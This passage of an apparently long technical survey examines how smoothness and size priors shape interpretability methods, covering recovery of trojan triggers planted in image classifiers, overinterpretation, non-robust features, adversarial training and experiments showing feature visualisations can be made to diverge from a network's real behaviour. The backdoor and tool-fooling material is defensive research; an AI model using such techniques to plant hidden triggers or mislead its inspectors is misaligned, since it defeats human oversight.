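On ImageNet, the L1 part of the size penalty is 1.6 for a mask of 1,600 pixels, whatever its shape. The smoothness penalty adds 0.00016 if the pixels form a 40 by 40 square and 0.0064 if none of them touch, so scattering them raises the sum of the two by about 0.4%. On traffic signs, scattering the pixels of an 8 by 8 square raises it by a third. These figures use the starting weights, which the program later multiplies or divides by a common factor, so the proportions stay the same. The large improvement on ImageNet therefore probably came mostly from terms other than the smoothness penalty.

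The published version, *Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), has no smoothness term in its objective. It keeps the size penalties and adds a separate step that prunes the recovered mask. The average F1 scores for traffic signs and ImageNet are the same in both versions to within rounding, and the average for Neural Cleanse on ImageNet matches only if one includes the inconsistent score of 0.616. Such close agreement would be surprising if Guo and colleagues had rerun the experiments with a different objective, so comparing the two versions cannot isolate the effect of smoothness.

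The later paper separates recovery from detection. Guo and colleagues applied their new detection rule to the triggers that Neural Cleanse had recovered on ImageNet, and the number of fully correct diagnoses rose from 2 to 15 out of 20 networks. Using TABOR's own triggers raised it only to 16, so better detection is weak evidence of better recovery.

Some of the scattered patterns called false triggers do fool the network, as Guo and colleagues found when they inserted them into clean pictures. They regard these as naturally existing backdoors, and *Training with More Confidence* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2022) likewise notes that networks trained on clean data can learn backdoor behaviour. A penalty that removes such patterns helps an inspector find the planted trigger, but it can also hide other patterns to which the network responds. A higher F1 score therefore does not show that the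 inspector has a more complete account of the network.

### Attribution maps on trojaned pictures

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted a wider range of patterns. They fine-tuned a ResNet50 on ImageNet pictures to implant 12 trojans of three types.

| Type | Triggers | Training pictures altered or relabelled | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
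| Patch | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 1 in 3,000 for each | 92.0–98.0% |
| Style | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 1 in 3,000 for each | 82.0–100% |
| Natural feature | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | About 1 in 1,500 for each | 30.8–42.8% |

A patch trojan is triggered by a 64 by 64 pixel picture pasted anywhere in the photograph, and a style trojan by redrawing the whole photograph in the texture of another image. For a natural-feature trojan, Casper and colleagues left the pictures unchanged and relabelled some that already contained the trigger object. Half of the patch and style trojans worked on any picture, and the other half only on pictures of one class.

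Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution tools on the easiest version of the task, using pictures that contained a patch. They measured the correlation between each tool's map and the patch's true position, using 100 pictures and two networks, a ResNet50 and a VGG19. For comparison, they included a simple edge detector that ignores the network. Most tools had difficulty beating it, and only occlusion, which covers one block of the picture at a time and records the change in the output, did so consistently.

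None of the 16 tools optimises a smooth mask, so the test does not evaluate Fong and Vedaldi's method. But occlusion has a related prior, because its blocks limit how fine the map can be, and a coarse map suits a 64 by 64 patch. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is known to have trouble with small features, large features and sets of features.

Correlation with the patch is also higher for a map that covers too much than for one that selects only what the network needs. If the network used a quarter of the patch, a map that marked exactly that quarter would score 0.48, while a map that marked the whole patch and an equal area around it would score 0.67. Smoothing can therefore raise the score even when it makes the map less precise.

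### Asking people to identify the trojan

Casper and colleagues then tested nine tools that synthesise a trigger without using any pictures that contain it. They surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the output of one tool, and the tenth saw the outputs of all nine. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table groups related tools.

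| Tool | Main prior | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| TABOR | Small, localised mask | Among the lowest |
| Feature visualisation with frequency scaling | Slow growth of fine detail | Among the lowest |
| Adversarial patch | TV penalty, random transformations | In between |
| Feature visualisation through a small image-producing network | Patterns that network produces easily | Among the highest for the target class |
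| Robust feature-level adversaries, two versions | Image generator | Among the highest |
| SNAFUE | Patches cut from real images | Among the highest |

No single tool helped people identify the trojans more than half the time. Showing the output of every tool gave the best result, though not by a statistically significant margin. Casper and colleagues recommend using several tools together because each imposes a different prior.

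Casper and colleagues describe a TV penalty for only one tool, the adversarial patch, which was neither among the best nor the worst. The tools differ in so many other ways that its position is weak evidence about the penalty. The success of the image generator and the real patches is easier to interpret, because these tools produce recognisable things and the triggers were chosen to be recognisable to members of the public.

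The survey therefore measures readability and faithfulness together. A tool would fail if it recovered the exact pixels the network depended on but nobody could identify what they showed. This makes sense for a benchmark of tools meant for people, but it favours priors that produce familiar-looking images.

None of the tools succeeded on the style trojans. A weak response from the network doesn't explain this failure, since elephant skin worked on 100% of pictures and the fork on only 30.8%. For these trojans, Casper and colleagues gave TABOR a uniform mask and relaxed its penalties so that the pattern could cover the whole picture, but removing the preference for small regions was not enough.

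They add that planted trojans are usually very strong associations, so finding one may be much easier than finding a real fault. The results may also depend on details of the survey, because it used only 12 trojans and multiple-choice questions.

### Triggers that do not match the prior

Most of these experiments planted compact patches. Guo and colleagues excluded irregular triggers such as watermarks, arguing that attackers usually choose simple ones. Casper and colleagues blurred the edges of their patches to keep the network from simply learning to react to sharp edges, but the blurring also made the patches more like the smooth images that a smoothness prior favours. If a prior for compact shapes helps to recover a compact patch, that shows the prior suited the planted pattern, but not that it would help with an unknown one.

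The prior is easier to justify when the user has other information about the trigger. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) concerns triggers that can exist as objects in front of a camera. Its search looks for one image $v$ to add to every photograph:

$$\min_v \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(y_t, f(x+v)) + \lambda_1 \mathrm{TV}(v) + \lambda_2 \lVert v \rVert_1\big]$$

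The result isn't something a person could wear or hold, so a later step chooses a practical trigger from a set of candidates.

The same objective would heavily penalise a faint pattern spread over the whole picture. In a greyscale photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a checkerboard that adds 0.05 to one pixel and subtracts it from the next has an L1 norm of about 2,500 and a per-axis total variation of about 10,000 at $\beta = 1$. A flat 24 by 24 patch that adds 0.5 has an L1 norm of 288 and a total variation of 48. The checkerboard's L1 penalty is about 9 times the patch's, but its TV penalty is about 200 times the patch's.

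If the penalties apply to a mask instead, the TV penalty for such a trigger is zero, because a mask with the value 0.1 at every pixel has no differences between neighbours. The mask's L1 norm is about 5,000, more than that of a full-strength 64 by 64 patch, so the sparsity penalty now counts against the trigger. TABOR's terms on $\Delta'$ also penalise it, because 90% of the colour pattern counts as lying outside the mask.

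*InverTune* (2025), a defence for models that match images with text, claims that a search over a mask and a pattern can reconstruct spatially distributed triggers and even transformations of the whole image. The formula can represent any fixed pattern, however scattered or faint, if the penalties allow it. But a change of style alters each photograph differently, so no single mask and pattern can reproduce it exactly. At best, the search finds a fixed pattern that has a similar effect on the network.

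Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, make a similar criticism of earlier methods. These methods assume that the trigger is a static pattern of pixels, and they fail when the trigger is defined by features inside the network. Wang, Mei and colleagues therefore apply a mask to a layer's activations as well. If $a$ is the list of activations, $m$ the mask and $t$ the pattern, they look for a set of the form

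$$H = \{a : m \odot a = m \odot t\}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. In other words, the backdoor fixes some of the activations and leaves the others free. The search also learns a function that changes input pictures so that their activations fall close to this set. It limits the size of the mask over the activations, so it still assumes that the backdoor uses relatively few of them, but it does not require the trigger to be compact in the picture.

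*Beyond Small Patches* (2026) takes another approach to triggers of different shapes. Its method, TRIM, replaces one candidate region of a picture at a time with plausible content and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. For large pictures, an image generator supplies the content. TRIM needs neither gradients nor a smoothness penalty, but the choice of candidate regions now acts as the prior. If the trigger is scattered across many regions, replacing any one of them may leave enough of it for the backdoor to still work.

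## Evidence that networks use fine and scattered patterns

Planted triggers are mostly compact because researchers choose compact shapes for them. Several experiments suggest that some of the patterns a classifier learns from ordinary photographs are instead faint, fine or scattered across the picture.

### Confident predictions from 5% of the pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, played a preservation game with no smoothness prior. Most of their tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Let $x_S$ be a copy of a photograph that keeps the pixels in a set $S$ and has the dataset's average colour everywhere else. They looked for a minimal set with

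$$f_c(x_S) \ge \tau$$

where $f_c$ is the probability of the predicted class and $\tau$ is a threshold such as 0.99. The search masks one pixel at a time, always the one whose loss lowers the probability least. For the larger ImageNet photographs, it ranks the pixels by their gradients and masks many at once.

One test kept only the last 5% of pixels to survive this search, about 51 of 1,024. The table gives the percentage of test pictures that each network classified correctly.

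| Network | Full pictures | Selected 5% | Random 5% | New network trained on selected 5% | New network trained on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

On average, the networks were slightly more confident about the selected pixels than about the full pictures. Four people classified 100 pictures reduced in this way with 19.2% accuracy, compared with about 94% for full pictures. Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where the classifier responds strongly to regions where a person sees nothing relevant to the class.

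On ImageNet, the Inception v3 classifier needed an average of 9.1% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence. These pixels were often outside the object. For a pizza, they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

A TV penalty would make such sets very hard to find, because scattered pixels have a much longer outline than a compact patch.

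The search keeps whichever pixels preserve the network's own prediction, so the high accuracy on them is not very surprising. The finding is that such small sets exist. Training a new network on the selected pixels better tests whether they contain real information about the class. However, the search used the predicted class to select them, so their positions alone may reveal the class to the new network. Training a network on the positions, with the colours blanked out, would measure how much they reveal.

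### The objection from intact pictures

A set of pixels can be enough for a confident prediction on its own and still not matter when the rest of the picture is present. Suppose a network is confident whenever the total evidence for "dog" exceeds 1, and the head contributes 5 while 51 scattered pixels together contribute 1.1. The scattered pixels would be enough alone. But removing them from the full photograph leaves the head's evidence of 5, so the prediction doesn't change. A saliency mask that selected the head would then be the better explanation.

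The masked pictures are also unlike anything in the training set, so Fong and Vedaldi's argument from normal operating conditions applies to them. There are more than $10^{86}$ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, so a search could find a set that provokes an odd response, much as activation maximisation does.

Some of Carter and colleagues' own results support this objection. One ResNet18 classified its selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but another, trained from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on the same pixels. Their two search methods also found different sets of pixels on CIFAR-10. For ResNet20, many of the selected pixels lay along the bottom border only because of how the program broke ties. Carter and colleagues reply, correctly, that each set is sufficient whichever method found it, but if many different sets are sufficient, no single one shows what the network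 relies on.

The sets were larger for photographs that the network had classified correctly than for those it had misclassified, at every confidence threshold. Confidence does not explain the difference, because the network was less confident about its mistakes, and lower confidence would normally make the sets larger. The size of a set therefore gives some information about how the network performs on the full picture, but it doesn't show that the network depends on those particular pixels.

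### Training on labels that look wrong

A test on unmodified photographs avoids most of this objection. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, ran one for what they call non-robust features. With two classes labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

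It is robust if it remains useful after the most damaging small change $\delta$ to each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\inf_\delta \, y\,f(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps to classify ordinary photographs, but an adversary can cancel or reverse it with a change that people do not notice.

Ilyas and colleagues added a small adversarial perturbation to each training photograph so that an ordinary classifier assigned it a chosen target class, then relabelled the photograph as that class. The whole training set looks mislabelled to a person. The researchers trained new networks on it and tested them on the original test photographs with the correct labels.

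| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on a reduced ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Random target classes | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Target class fixed by the true class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The last row is the strictest test. If every photograph of a cat has the label "dog", a network that learns from visible shapes will classify real cats as dogs and be wrong almost every time. The new network was right 43.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. It must have learned patterns from the perturbations that also occur in ordinary photographs.

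This experiment comes close to showing that the patterns are evidence and not artefacts. They changed the output of an ordinary classifier, and they predict the correct class in unaltered pictures. However, the networks in the final test were new and had only these patterns to learn from, so the experiment doesn't measure how much an ordinary network relies on the patterns when it can also use shapes.

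Not every adversarial perturbation has this property. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed perturbations from which a network cannot learn to classify ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. Removing only these bugs would improve faithfulness, but a smoothness prior cannot single them out.

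Other papers dispute how useful or strange the predictive patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) points out that if these patterns were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of them are small patterns that look meaningless in isolation but are entangled with features people recognise. If so, an explanation that shows only the recognisable feature may be correct but incomplete.

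Ilyas and colleagues conclude that priors meant to make explanations more readable hide features that are predictive for standard networks. This conclusion does not automatically apply to smoothness priors, because a non-robust feature is not necessarily fine or scattered. For example, brightening all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.009, on a scale from 0 to 1, is a barely visible change with an L2 norm of about 0.5, but it does not increase the total variation. To show that a TV penalty hides predictive features, we need evidence that networks use fine detail.

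### High frequencies in ordinary photographs

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, separated photographs into low and high frequencies and tested networks on each part. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the high-frequency part contained only waves with a period shorter than about 2.7 pixels. The paper shows eight photographs that a ResNet18 classified correctly from the original and from the high-frequency part alone, but misclassified from the low-frequency part. To a person, the low-frequency part looks almost identical to the original, while the high-frequency part is barely perceptible.

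These eight photographs show that such cases exist, but not how common they are, because Wang and colleagues selected the photographs. Another experiment suggests that low frequencies carry most of the usable information. A network trained only on the low-frequency parts classified 75.2% of the original test photographs correctly, while one trained only on the high-frequency parts got 10.0%, no better than guessing. When the high-frequency part also included coarser waves, with periods up to 8 pixels, accuracy was only 20.0%.

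That comparison may underestimate how useful high frequencies are to a network. When a network is trained without low frequencies, their presence in the test images may disrupt its response. Ilyas and colleagues avoided this problem by training their networks on pictures with the full range of frequencies.

Wang and colleagues also tested an object detector on COCO. Its average precision fell from 35.6% to 27.5% when they removed the high frequencies. The remaining low frequencies were not enough to maintain performance, so the objection to Carter and colleagues' sufficient sets doesn't apply. But the blurred picture is still an edited input, and some small objects in it are hard for people to recognise too. In 1,684 of the 5,000 pictures, the detector recognised some objects better without the high frequencies.

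In another test, they left the pictures intact and smoothed the filters in the network's first layer by mixing each weight with its neighbours. At the strongest setting, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. This suggests the network was using fine detail in intact pictures. The size of the drop is less informative, because the later layers had adapted to the original filters and smoothing also changed their inputs in other ways.

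A smoothness prior on a visualisation tends to hide any fine detail the network relies on. A smooth saliency mask can include a fine texture, but it doesn't show that the network relies on the texture rather than the shape.

Evidence can also be spread out at a coarser scale in newer networks. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied CLIP vision transformers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features. People usually interpret each feature by looking at the patches where it is most active. Han and colleagues traced which patches of the picture caused the activation, and these often differed from the most active ones. One feature seemed to respond to an open mouth but also needed eyes and a nose. When they inserted patches into a picture, the traced patches restored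 the activation more effectively than the most active ones. An explanation showing only a compact region around the mouth would have been misleading, although the eyes and nose it left out are recognisable parts of a face, not isolated pixels.

### Networks whose pictures need no smoothness prior

Adversarial training changes the network instead of the explanation. At each step, the program looks for the small change to a training picture that does the most damage, then adjusts the weights to classify the changed picture correctly:

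$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}_\theta(x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\mathcal{L}_\theta$ for the classification error. The training discourages the network from relying on non-robust features, because the inner search can reverse them.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks with ordinary ones. They ran inversion on the second-to-last layer with no penalty on the image, changing one photograph until its representation matched that of another. The result often still looked like the starting photograph when they used the ordinary network, but resembled the target when they used the adversarially trained one, even for objects from classes absent from the training data.

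They then limited how far the image could move from its starting point. A small change was enough to make the ordinary network's representation match the target, but the adversarially trained network's representation could match it only when the limit was much larger than the changes used in training. For the adversarially trained network, images with similar representations seem to look alike.

Activation maximisation showed a similar contrast between the two networks. The ordinary network's results mostly looked meaningless, while each unit in the adversarially trained network produced a recognisable pattern that recurred when the optimisation started from different images, including noise. The same concept appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. Engstrom and colleagues say that regularisation improves the ordinary network's pictures only modestly, "potentially at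 the cost of suppressing useful features".

These searches had no smoothness penalty, so we can attribute the recognisable shapes and smooth areas to the adversarially trained network, which we cannot do for an ordinary network whose pictures need a penalty to look that way. Training now imposes the prior instead, and someone still has to choose which changes the network should ignore. But if people deploy the adversarially trained network, the resulting picture describes the network they use.

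A network may still use scattered evidence even if its visualisations are recognisable. Carter and colleagues found overinterpretation in an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which classified small sets of meaningless-looking pixels with at least 99% confidence. The objection about intact pictures also applies to this result.

### Adversarial training with smoothed feature maps

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, combined adversarial training with smoothing inside the network. After an early layer, they blur the activation map $A$ of each channel with a Gaussian filter $G$, remix the channels and add the result to the original:

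$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}(G(A))$$

The block passes on the original map along with a smoothed copy, so later layers still have access to the fine detail.

They compared three networks on each of three datasets: Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (ten easy ImageNet classes). The table gives results for plain gradient maps. Sparsity is high if a few pixels hold most of the map's total. Instability measures how much the map changes relative to the change in the network's output, so lower is better. Faithfulness is the score on a removal test, and higher is better.

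| Dataset and training | Accuracy (%) | Sparsity | Instability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.9 | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9 | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial and smoothed | 80.3 | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9 | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5 | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial and smoothed | 80.8 | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
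| ImageNette, ordinary | 96.3 | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8 | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette, adversarial and smoothed | 66.6 | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser but less stable by this measure. Smoothing recovered about two thirds of the lost stability on Fashion-MNIST and four fifths on ImageNette, but almost none on CIFAR-10. On all three datasets, the ordinary network's maps were still the most stable. By a different measure, which compares the maps before and after adding noise to the picture, adversarial training improved stability and smoothing improved it further.

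Smoothing raised the faithfulness of the gradient maps on all three datasets. But with integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a blank picture to the photograph, faithfulness fell from 0.31 to 0.28 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.40 to 0.38 on ImageNette, and stayed at 0.49 on CIFAR-10. All these scores come from different networks, which may differ in how sensitive they are to removed pixels. The main comparison does not include a network that combines smoothing with ordinary training, so the effect of smoothing alone is unknown.

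Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate the maps from 1 to 5. Their average agreement that the map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing added. Their trust in the classification averaged 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14 respectively. The study used Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, on which the two adversarially trained networks were about 10 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one. A network's maps can therefore lead people to trust it more even when it makes more mistakes.

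### How networks process optimised pictures

A visualisation may look natural and still activate the network differently from a photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this with an ordinary Inception-V1 and Olah's standard method. They generated a visualisation for each class and compared its activations in every layer with those of photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

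The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In those first layers, the optimised picture of a cat resembled photographs of cats about as much as a photograph of a pizza did. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how the network processes natural images.

This is strong evidence against treating the pictures as typical inputs, but the conclusion goes somewhat beyond what the experiment tested. Photographs of one class also share backgrounds, such as the sky behind aeroplanes, which an optimised picture may leave out. A picture can show a pattern that the last layer responds to without reproducing everything else in a photograph. The experiment covered one network and one prior, so it can't show whether a TV penalty would raise or lower the similarity. Geirhos and colleagues propose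 that anyone who introduces a new visualisation method should run the same test, which would be a good way to compare penalty weights.

They also altered networks to see how far visualisations could diverge from normal behaviour. In one network, they added a small classifier that distinguished photographs from visualisations with 99.49% accuracy and switched a unit's behaviour accordingly, so that the unit responded to feathers in photographs but its visualisation showed a doughnut. When they did this to every unit in the last layer, the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they gave all 512 units of a layer almost the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy. This second method works because optimised pictures cause much higher activations than natural ones. Both methods depend on the two kinds of picture being easy to tell apart, so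 the standard priors had not kept the search among natural inputs.

### What a maximum reveals about a function

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what a user can predict from a perfect search, which finds the pictures that give a unit its highest and lowest activations, along with both values. If the activations range from 0 to 1, guessing 0.5 for every new picture is never wrong by more than 0.5. No rule based on the two pictures can guarantee a smaller maximum error for neural networks in general, because for any such rule, some network has the same two pictures but at least one input where the rule is wrong by 0.5 or more.

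Even for a weighted sum of two pixels, the optimal picture reveals the sign of each weight but not its size. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the functions $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ both have their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black. But when only the first pixel is white, the first function gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. The picture that maximises both functions is uniform, so a TV penalty would not change it.

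These results concern the worst case, so they do not imply that visualisations are useless for the networks people train in practice. The human studies with MACO and VITAL found that pictures can help people predict some responses. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations alongside natural examples, and using them to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them.

Stronger guarantees require assumptions about the network. Suppose a unit's activation, scaled to run from 0 to 1, changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between pictures. At distance $d$ from the maximum, the activation is then at least $1 - Ld$, so within a distance of $1/(2L)$ it must be closer to the maximum than to the minimum. This region covers a useful range of pictures if $L$ is small enough. A TV penalty does not change $L$, because it smooths only the displayed picture and not the network's response to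 changes in its input. Adversarial training does affect that response by penalising large changes in the output after small changes in the input, but it does not by itself provide a known value of $L$.
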